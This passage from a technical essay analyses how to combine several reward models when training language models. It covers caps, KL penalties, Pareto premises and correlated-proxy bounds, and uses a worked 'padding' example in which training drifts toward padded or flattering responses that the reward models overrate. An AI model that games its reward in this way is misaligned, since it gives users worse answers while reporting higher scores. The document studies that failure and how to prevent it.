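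p(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / Z(x)

where the weights can be any real numbers. To see why this policy is the closest, suppose that p meets the targets and let q be any other policy that meets them. Subtracting two KL divergences gives

KL(q ‖ π₀) − KL(q ‖ p) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ − E[log Z(x)]

The right side is the same for every policy that meets the targets, including p. For p the left side is just KL(p ‖ π₀), since the divergence of p from itself is zero. Therefore

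KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ π₀) + KL(q ‖ p)

The last term is positive unless q and p are identical, so every other policy that meets the targets is further from the reference policy than p is.

Some targets require a policy that gives certain responses zero probability. Finite weights cannot produce such a policy, because an exponential is never zero, but they can come arbitrarily close to it.

The formula for p also gives the best policy under a weighted sum of the scores with a KL penalty of strength β, if the weight on score i is βwᵢ. So the developer still gets a policy that is optimal for a penalized weighted sum, despite asking only for target scores.

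A cap can make a score's weight negative, because it subtracts its multiplier from whatever weight the score already had. An equality constraint can also make the weight negative, but floors preserve the signs of the weights, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). Pareto indifference allows negative weights, but the Pareto premise does not.

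This is consistent with the proof by Skalse and Abate that no single reward function reproduces a ranking with a threshold. They require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, whereas the weights derived here only have to make one policy score highest. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

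### Weights that depend on the starting policy

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this duality to avoid adjusting the multipliers during training. They maximize a main reward r under a KL penalty while requiring minimum scores on several safety models. Let hⱼ(x, y) be the amount by which a response exceeds requirement j. They first find the non-negative multipliers λⱼ that minimize

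D(λ) = β × E_x[log E_y[exp((r(x, y) + λ₁h₁(x, y) + … + λₘhₘ(x, y)) / β)]]

and then train the policy once, with those multipliers as fixed weights. The inner average runs over responses from the reference policy, so a developer can estimate the weights before training begins. It also means that a different reference policy leads to different weights for the same requirements.

In the padding example, the signs can even reverse. Suppose the developer wants scores of 0.93 on model 1 and 0.925 on model 2. The only policy with these scores gives the plain response 8% of the time, the good one 91% and the padded one 1%, and its true reward is 0.90.

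| Reference policy (plain, good, padded) | Weight on model 1 | Weight on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 39%, 1% | −4.6 | 7.4 |
| 60%, 39.99%, 0.01% | 4.7 | −1.9 |

Both rows lead to the same policy. But from the second reference policy, training has to make padding a hundred times more common to hit the targets, so it has to give positive weight to the reward model that overrates padding most. The weights measure how hard training must push to get from the starting policy to the target, not how much a point of each score adds to the true reward. In this example, the true reward is −5 times the first score plus 6 times the second, wherever training starts.

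The targets also need a reference point, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. So Huang and colleagues state each requirement as a margin over the reference policy's score.

### The padding example under caps

The table below compares several ways to train in the padding example, starting from probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The last three rows have no KL penalty.

| What the developer asks for | Model 1 | Model 2 | True reward |
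|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, with a KL penalty that brings model 1 to 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Closest policy that scores 0.93 on both models | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Highest equal-weight sum, with caps of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest equal-weight sum, with caps of 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Highest equal-weight sum, without caps | 2.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

Requiring 0.93 on both models works well because they differ only in how they score the padded response, so a policy can score the same on both only if it never pads. Weights of about −15 and 18, with β = 1, bring both scores within 0.002 of the target. The resulting policy improves on the equal-weight policy because the targets make use of this difference between the models. The improvement did not come from training less, since the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.65, compared with 0.48 for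 the equal-weight policy. The policy also did not give up score, since it scores as high on model 1 and higher on model 2. A developer who had set the targets at 0.93 and 0.89 would have got the equal-weight policy.

The caps work for a related reason. A padded response uses as much of model 1's cap as two good responses, but it adds only 3.5 to the sum, while the two good responses add 4. With caps of 1, always giving the good response produces the highest sum. With caps of 1.1, always giving the good response stays below the caps, and only padding can raise the sum further, so the policy with the highest sum pads 10% of the time. Setting the caps a tenth too high lowers the true reward by a fifth, though the result is still much better than training without caps.

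#### Why the KL term matters

With both caps at 1.1, the multiplier on model 1's cap is 1.5, which changes the equal weights to −0.5 and 1. The good response and the padded one then both total 0.5, and every mixture of the two maximizes the weighted sum. This includes a policy that always pads, which violates both caps.

This problem is general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the constrained optimum is always among the policies that maximize the weighted total at the ideal multipliers. But Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that many other policies usually maximize it too, and they may violate the constraints. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play cannot be exploited.

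A KL penalty removes the ambiguity because, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes, it gives the objective a single best policy. Moskovitz and colleagues, citing Szepesvári, warn that ideal multipliers may not work as fixed weights. For μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which minimize KL divergence, this warning does not apply to the ideal solution, but it may still apply to an actual network, which cannot represent every policy and may settle on a worse one.

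### When the models make the same mistake

Caps lose most of their advantage if the models agree. Suppose model 2 also gives the padded response a score of 2, so that the two models are identical. Then only the sum of the two weights matters. For any attainable target, the closest policy that meets it lies on the path that ordinary training with a KL penalty would follow, so a cap can only determine where on this path to stop.

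The highest true reward on the path is 0.61, at a score of 0.86. A developer who knew this could set the cap at 0.86, but stopping early would give the same policy. If the developer drops the KL penalty and maximizes the score under a cap of 1, the cap doesn't determine which policy results, because always giving the good response and giving an even mix of plain and padded ones both score exactly 1.

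### What caps still assume

A developer who chooses caps by looking only at the scores gives up the Pareto premise but still relies on Pareto indifference, the assumption that policies with the same expected scores are equally good. Suppose the padding example had a fourth, flattering response that scores 1 on both models but has a true reward of −1. With caps of 1, a policy that always flatters gets the same scores as one that always gives the good response. If the developer adds a KL penalty, the ratio of flattering to good responses stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the weights, so any protection against flattery comes from the reference policy rather than the caps.

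Pareto indifference is also hard to combine with the idea that quality peaks at some combination of average scores. Suppose two policies score 0.4 and 0.6 on a reward model and both have a true reward of 0.6, while a third policy scores 0.5 and has a true reward of 0.7. Using each of the first two policies on a random half of the prompts also gives an average score of 0.5, but a true reward of only 0.6, so the average score doesn't determine the true reward. In general, if the true reward is an average over responses and depends only on the average scores, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant, which has no peak inside the range of attainable scores.

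If quality rises and then falls during training with a single reward model, that is therefore direct evidence against Pareto indifference. The same pattern isn't necessarily evidence against it when there are several reward models, because training can follow a curved path through the possible combinations of scores. In the padding example, the true reward rises and then falls during training even though it is exactly a weighted sum of the two scores, with one negative weight.

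The surface that Moskovitz and colleagues fitted to their two scores has a peak, so if their evaluation is an average over responses, the surface can't be correct for every policy.

### Average scores and single responses

A cap on the expected score also allows single responses to exceed it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for safety limits in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their setting, a separate model gives each response a cost, and any cost above zero counts as unsafe. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

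They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer. Their own method reduced the number of unsafe responses. It counts only the positive part of each cost, so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that a guarantee that holds only on average leaves a model open to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards.

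Rare responses with extreme scores greatly widen the gap between averages and single responses. If one response in a thousand scores 1,000 and the rest score 0, the average is 1. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who maximizes a bounded function of the expected score while keeping KL divergence small. If the errors are heavy-tailed, this still leads to catastrophic Goodhart, in which nearly optimal policies are hardly better than the reference policy. A cap on each response's score prevents this, because rare responses then can't raise the average by much. But it can't correct a wrong score below the cap. A worthless response that scores 0.9 still counts as nearly as good as an excellent one that scores 1.

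## Defences of the weighted sum and narrower versions of the premise

A defender of the weighted sum can accept the earlier points about misleading scores and still hold that Harsanyi's argument is sound. On this view, the Pareto premise is about what people really want, or how good a response really is in each respect. Reward models only estimate these quantities, so a bad estimate is a statistical error that doesn't make the premise false.

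### Adding up estimates

This defence is right about the premise, and it even gives a reason to add estimates. Let u₁ to uₙ be the real qualities of a response, and suppose that its overall value is a weighted sum of them. The developer can't observe the qualities, so under expected utility theory she should maximize the expected value of the sum, given all her evidence:

E[w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ | evidence] = w₁E[u₁ | evidence] + … + wₙE[uₙ | evidence]

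Expected values can be added even when the errors in the estimates are correlated. If every score were the expected quality of the response given everything the developer knows, she could add the scores without correcting for shared errors, because each score would already account for them.

Ordinary reward models don't produce such scores. Developers fit them to recorded comparisons, and nothing in the fitting lowers a response's score merely because the response is unlike the data. Suppose the developer in the padding example finds the padded response unfamiliar. For each model, she thinks there is an even chance that the score is right and an even chance that the response is worth −1. The expected values are then 0.5 and 0.25, instead of the raw scores of 2 and 1.5. The expected values total 0.75, which is below the good response's total of 2, whereas the raw scores total 3.5, which is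 above it.

So the defence justifies adding corrected estimates, not raw scores. To correct the scores, the developer has to know how much each model overrates unfamiliar responses. She can't learn this from the scores alone, because an error that all the models share can't be detected from them.

### Uncertainty about which reward is right

A weighted sum can also be right when the developer has several candidate rewards and doesn't know which is correct. Suppose a robot can stay put or move one square per turn along a row of three squares. Reward L gives 1 for each turn in the left square, and reward R gives 1 for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns L a probability of 50.1% and R 49.9%, and it can't learn more.

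If the robot weights each reward by its probability and maximizes the sum, it goes left and stays there forever. This policy earns an expected 0.501 per turn, while going back and forth earns only 0.25, because the robot spends half its turns in the middle. Staying left has the higher expected reward even though it looks like a typical case of overoptimization, in which a tiny difference in probability makes R irrelevant. Suppose that, before anyone knows the probabilities, L and R are equally likely to be the more probable reward. Then following whichever is more probable earns an expected 0.5 per turn under either reward, while alternating earns 0.25.

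This argument doesn't need the Pareto premise, because the weights are probabilities and the sum is the expected true reward. However, it works only if the true reward is among the candidates and has a reasonable probability. That is doubtful for language models, because the rewards that developers write down or learn are usually simpler than what people care about. If the only candidates are the two models from the padding example, padding has the higher expected reward whatever their probabilities.

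The candidates must also have comparable scales. A candidate that can reach very high values in unusual situations will dominate the sum even if it is improbable. Rescaling every candidate to the same range prevents this, though each way of rescaling introduces some distortion.

The harm done by a wrong probability depends on how well the options that suit one reward do under the other. Suppose the robot could also stay in a square worth 0.7 under L and 0.5 under R. Its expected value is 0.60, so the robot would choose it and do tolerably well under either reward. Suppose instead that there are two extra squares, one worth 1.5 under L and −0.1 under R, and the other with those values reversed. The robot then chooses the square that suits L, which has an expected value of 0.70, and gets −0.1 per turn if R is correct. A slight change in the probabilities would make it choose the other square.

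The robot's inability to learn matters too. If it had 100 turns and could find out the correct reward in the first 10, it would earn about 90 instead of 50. Developers can usually learn in this way, because they can ask people about the responses that a policy produces.

#### Diminishing returns

The case for staying left also depends on the thousandth turn being worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + log n). After 1,000 turns, the next one is worth only 0.13. As long as both rewards have some probability, even if the probabilities are very unequal, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, because the value of another turn on the left eventually falls so low that the robot gains by going right.

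The robot still maximizes a probability-weighted sum, but each reward in the sum now levels off as it grows. Diminishing returns are therefore an objection to adding raw scores, but not to adding suitably transformed ones. For a language model, they often apply within a single response, where the tenth caveat is worth less than the first. A developer can allow for this by transforming each response's scores before adding them.

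### Reshaping the scores before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose such a change. For each prompt and each reward model, the developer picks a reference response that is good enough. Write cᵢ(x) for its score on model i. The new total is

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁(x, y) − c₁(x)) + … + log σ(rₙ(x, y) − cₙ(x))

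where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(rᵢ − cᵢ) is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference on quality i. If the judgements on the different qualities are independent for a given response, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the response is good on the first quality and the second and all the rest. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so u is the logarithm of that probability. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy is then the reference policy restricted to responses that people judge good in every respect.

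Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total. But the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both, compared with 45% for the second. Under the new total, the first response therefore gains 1.8 times as much probability as the second.

The change also weakens the incentive to raise an already high score. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores with a penalty of 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

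The independence assumption can make the formula inaccurate. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two qualities, the formula gives a 25% chance that it is good on both, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 50%.

#### Results and limits

Wang and colleagues tested the method with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They judged a response successful if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 responses. The improvement appeared even in policies close to the starting model, where there was little overoptimization to prevent, so part of it probably came from a better balance between the two qualities.

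In tests with a single reward model, policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The gains depended on the choice of reference response. Setting the reference score to zero for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation, as one would expect when the zero point of each score is arbitrary.

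If one response scores higher than another on every reward model, it also has the higher transformed total, because the logarithm and σ are both increasing functions. The same does not always hold for the average scores of two policies. Suppose every reference score is 0, and one policy always scores 1 on every model, while another scores 3 on every model half the time and −0.5 otherwise, which averages 1.25. The second policy has the higher expected score on every model, but its transformed score averages −0.51 per model, compared with −0.31 for the first. The method therefore departs from the Pareto premise when a policy's average depends on a few very high scores, but follows it when every response improves.

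The transformation therefore doesn't remove an error that all the models share. In the padding example, with the good response as the reference, the padded response still has the highest total, though its lead over the good response shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6. Under exponential reweighting, the true reward therefore peaks at 0.76 instead of 0.67, but the policy still ends up always padding as the KL penalty weakens further. Unlike a cap on each response's scores, the transformation never removes the incentive to score higher.

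To use the method, a developer has to choose a reference level that is good enough and at which the reward model is still accurate. Checking that the level is good enough is easy. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and, in their tests on helpfulness alone, used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference level. Checking that the reward model is still accurate requires human judgements of responses near that level.

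### Closeness to the reference policy as another objective

Developers usually penalize distance from the reference policy, so one could treat closeness to it as another objective. The narrower premise would be that one policy is better than another if it scores higher on every reward model and is no further from the reference policy. This premise wouldn't apply to the usual overoptimized policy, which raises its scores by moving far from the reference policy.

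This restriction is too strong in one respect, because the narrower premise can never show that a trained policy is better than the reference policy. The reference policy is at distance zero from itself, so every other policy is further away. The premise can be a reason to choose one trained policy over another, but not a reason to train at all.

It is also false. Start from the usual probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and consider two trained policies.

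| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 6% plain, 76% good, 18% padded | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Training on the equal-weight sum with a KL penalty of 2/3 produces the second policy. It scores higher than the first on both reward models and stays closer to the reference policy, but it is much worse. Limiting the distance from the reference policy restricts how much a policy can change, but within that limit training still makes the changes that raise the scores most.

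#### A bound for correlated scores

One can get a real guarantee from closeness by adding information about how well the score tracks quality. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's responses. Let ΔJ be the trained policy's gain in expected score over the reference policy and ΔJ* its gain in true reward. Let σ and σ* be the standard deviations of the score and the true reward over the reference policy's responses. Then

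ΔJ*/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) × (ΔJ/σ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence, like KL divergence, measures how far the trained policy is from the reference policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, minus 1. The bound also requires that the reference policy be able to produce every response the trained policy can, which is normally true of language models.

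The bound follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder's standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times the score's. A policy at a given χ² divergence can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times the remainder's standard deviation. Any gain in score beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the padding example, the sum of the two scores has a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward under the reference policy. The table applies the bound to the policies that exponential reweighting produces, where λ is 1 divided by the penalty strength.

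| λ | Gain in score, in standard deviations | χ² divergence | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 11.2 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 47.8 | −0.83 | −0.77 |

At λ = 1, the developer can be sure that training has helped, even though the scores include a serious error. At λ = 2, the developer can no longer be sure, and the true reward has fallen below its starting level.

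Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst reward that has the given correlation with the score:

ΔJ*/σ* ≥ ρ × ΔJ/σ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (ΔJ/σ)²)

They train policies to maximize this worst case and report better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies* in several simulated environments. At λ = 1 their bound gives 0.29, the exact change. But their bound and the earlier one become positive at the same point, when ΔJ/σ exceeds √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), so the tighter bound doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

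#### Whether a developer can use the bound

The correlation is easier to check than most assumptions about reward models, because the developer doesn't have to anticipate what training will produce. They can sample responses from the reference policy, ask people to rate them, and compare the ratings with the reward model's scores. The estimate will be too high if the raters share the reward model's mistakes.

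The χ² divergence is the harder part because it grows very quickly when training makes rare responses common. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, this adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the χ² divergence. In general, the χ² divergence is at least exp(K) − 1 for a KL divergence of K. Wang and colleagues examined policies with a KL divergence of about 14. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the bound could certify such a policy only if its average score had risen by more than 470 standard deviations. The guarantee is therefore informative for small changes to the policy but practically useless for long training runs.

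χ² divergence may still be a useful penalty where it gives no guarantee. In an experiment with language models, *Correlated Proxies* used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on it, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. These are the results for the best penalty strength of each kind, and finding that strength required access to the true reward.

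For systems that act over many steps, the way the developer measures closeness to the reference policy also matters. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee the true reward in such settings. The penalty must also cover the situations the policy reaches. A chatbot that answers a single prompt avoids this problem because its response is the whole outcome.

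None of this justifies the Pareto premise, because the bound relies on evidence about how well a single score tracks quality, not on agreement between the reward models. That score may be a sum or one component. If one reward model passes the test on its own, the policy has improved, even if its scores on all the others fell. If a policy scores higher on every model but no model or sum of models passes the test, the bound gives no reason to prefer that policy.

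### Premises that come with a guarantee

A developer could instead keep the requirement of agreement but choose more carefully which rewards must agree. The guarantee holds if some non-negative combination of the rewards equals the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, even if the developer doesn't know which combination it is. In the padding example, adding a third model that scores the padded response −2 and the others 0 is enough, because the true reward is then the second score plus 1.25 times the third.

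Adding more rewards makes it more likely that the true one is included, but less likely that they all agree on which policy is better. If the list included every conceivable reward, no policy would count as better than another. A developer who hasn't noticed the padding also has no reason to add a reward model that penalizes it. Checking the sum against human ratings would reveal the gap only if the test included padded responses.

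#### All rewards within an angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of rewards geometrically. For a single prompt, one can write a reward as a list with one number per response and subtract the list's average, since adding a constant to every number doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. The angle between two such lists, treated as vectors, measures how different the rewards are. At 0° the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

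A change to the policy is also a vector, which lists how much each response's probability goes up or down. The change increases a reward if the angle between them is less than 90°. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the score. If the change makes an angle φ with the score, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward is sure to rise as long as φ is less than 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, training can continue as long as each step is less than 60° from the score, and must stop otherwise.

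The steps turn away from the score because probabilities can't be negative. Training that follows the steepest path goes straight until some response's probability reaches zero. The path then has to bend, and each further bend increases the angle between the steps and the score. Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for why quality rises and then falls. In their tests on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, so a fall is common but far from inevitable when training maximizes an imperfect reward.

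The stopping rule applies a version of the Pareto premise to infinitely many rewards. It accepts a step only if the step improves every reward within the angle θ. The rule is valid if θ is right, but the angle is a poor measure for language models because it counts all responses equally. In the padding example, the angle between the sum of the scores and the true reward is 115°, even though their correlation under the reference policy is 0.85. The rule wouldn't allow even the first step, but ordinary training with λ = 1 raises the true reward by 0.29.

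The rule becomes even stricter when there are many responses. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Moving probability from one response to another that scores 4 points higher makes an angle of about 89.8° with the list of scores, because the move leaves nearly all of the million entries unchanged. The rule would allow this move only if the developer knew that the true reward was within 0.2° of the score. Real prompts have far more possible responses, most of them gibberish, and no one could establish that the true reward is that close to the score.

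#### Sums of learned objectives

Drago and colleagues instead ask whether maximizing a weighted sum of several objectives learned from comparisons produces a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, meaning that no other policy does better on one of them without doing worse on another. Different sets of objectives can explain the same comparisons equally well, so even a perfect fit may not recover the true ones.

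They prove that a policy that maximizes the equal-weight sum of the learned objectives also maximizes the equal-weight sum of the true ones. With two objectives, a policy that maximizes any weighted sum of the learned objectives also maximizes some weighted sum of the true ones. With three or more, the policy is sure to be Pareto-optimal if the weights are close enough to equal, which for three objectives means within about 0.41 of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

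Even within this range, the developer may not get what she asked for. In the earlier example, each learned function is −1/3 of the matching true objective plus 2/3 of each of the other two. If she gives the learned functions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true objectives get weights of about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47. The resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, but it gives the least weight to the objective she cared about most. If she puts all the weight on the first learned function, the first true objective gets a negative weight. The theorem then guarantees only that no other policy is better on all three true objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

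The theorem also does not support the Pareto premise for the learned functions, because all three learned scores can rise while one true objective gets worse. In the same set, suppose a new policy gains 1, 1 and 5 points on the learned functions. It then gains about 3.67 points on each of the first two true objectives but loses about 0.33 on the third. Only the total gain, 7 points, is the same for the learned functions and the true objectives.

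All these results assume that the learned model reproduces the expert's comparisons exactly and that the objectives are weighted sums of known features. A developer can test the first assumption on comparisons held back from training, but only for familiar behaviour.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Most of these guarantees fail on responses that are missing from the reward models' training data, so an obvious remedy is to add such responses. A developer can pause training, collect responses from the current policy, retrain the reward models on them and continue. In the padding example, people would see padded responses and mark them as worse than good ones, and retraining on those ratings would correct both models.

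Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried a version that needs no new human judgements. Their method repeatedly selects responses by best-of-n sampling, then adjusts the reward model to score them lower relative to those of a fixed reference policy. The model must still predict the original human comparisons well. High scores should therefore fall unless the comparisons support them.

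On a task of summarizing forum posts, best-of-n sampling produced summaries that beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the retrained one. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the new scores without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data and still performed well, which suggests that such distance is harmful mainly because reward models are unreliable there.

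Like Dai and colleagues' method, this one can't correct a bias in the original comparisons, such as a preference for long summaries. Fresh comparisons from an AI judge may not help either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

Fresh human comparisons do add outside information. If people rate a sample of the current policy's responses, the developer can also estimate whether the total score's covariance with quality has turned negative, which is when exponential reweighting starts to do harm. She doesn't need to know in advance where the scores will go wrong, as long as she checks often enough to notice.

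A Pareto comparison also depends on which versions of the reward models the developer uses, since a policy that scored higher than its predecessor on every old model may score lower on every retrained one. The latest versions deserve more trust because they were trained on the latest responses, but only to the extent that people can judge those responses. If annotators can't tell that a confident medical answer is wrong, another round of comparisons will train every reward model to score it highly.
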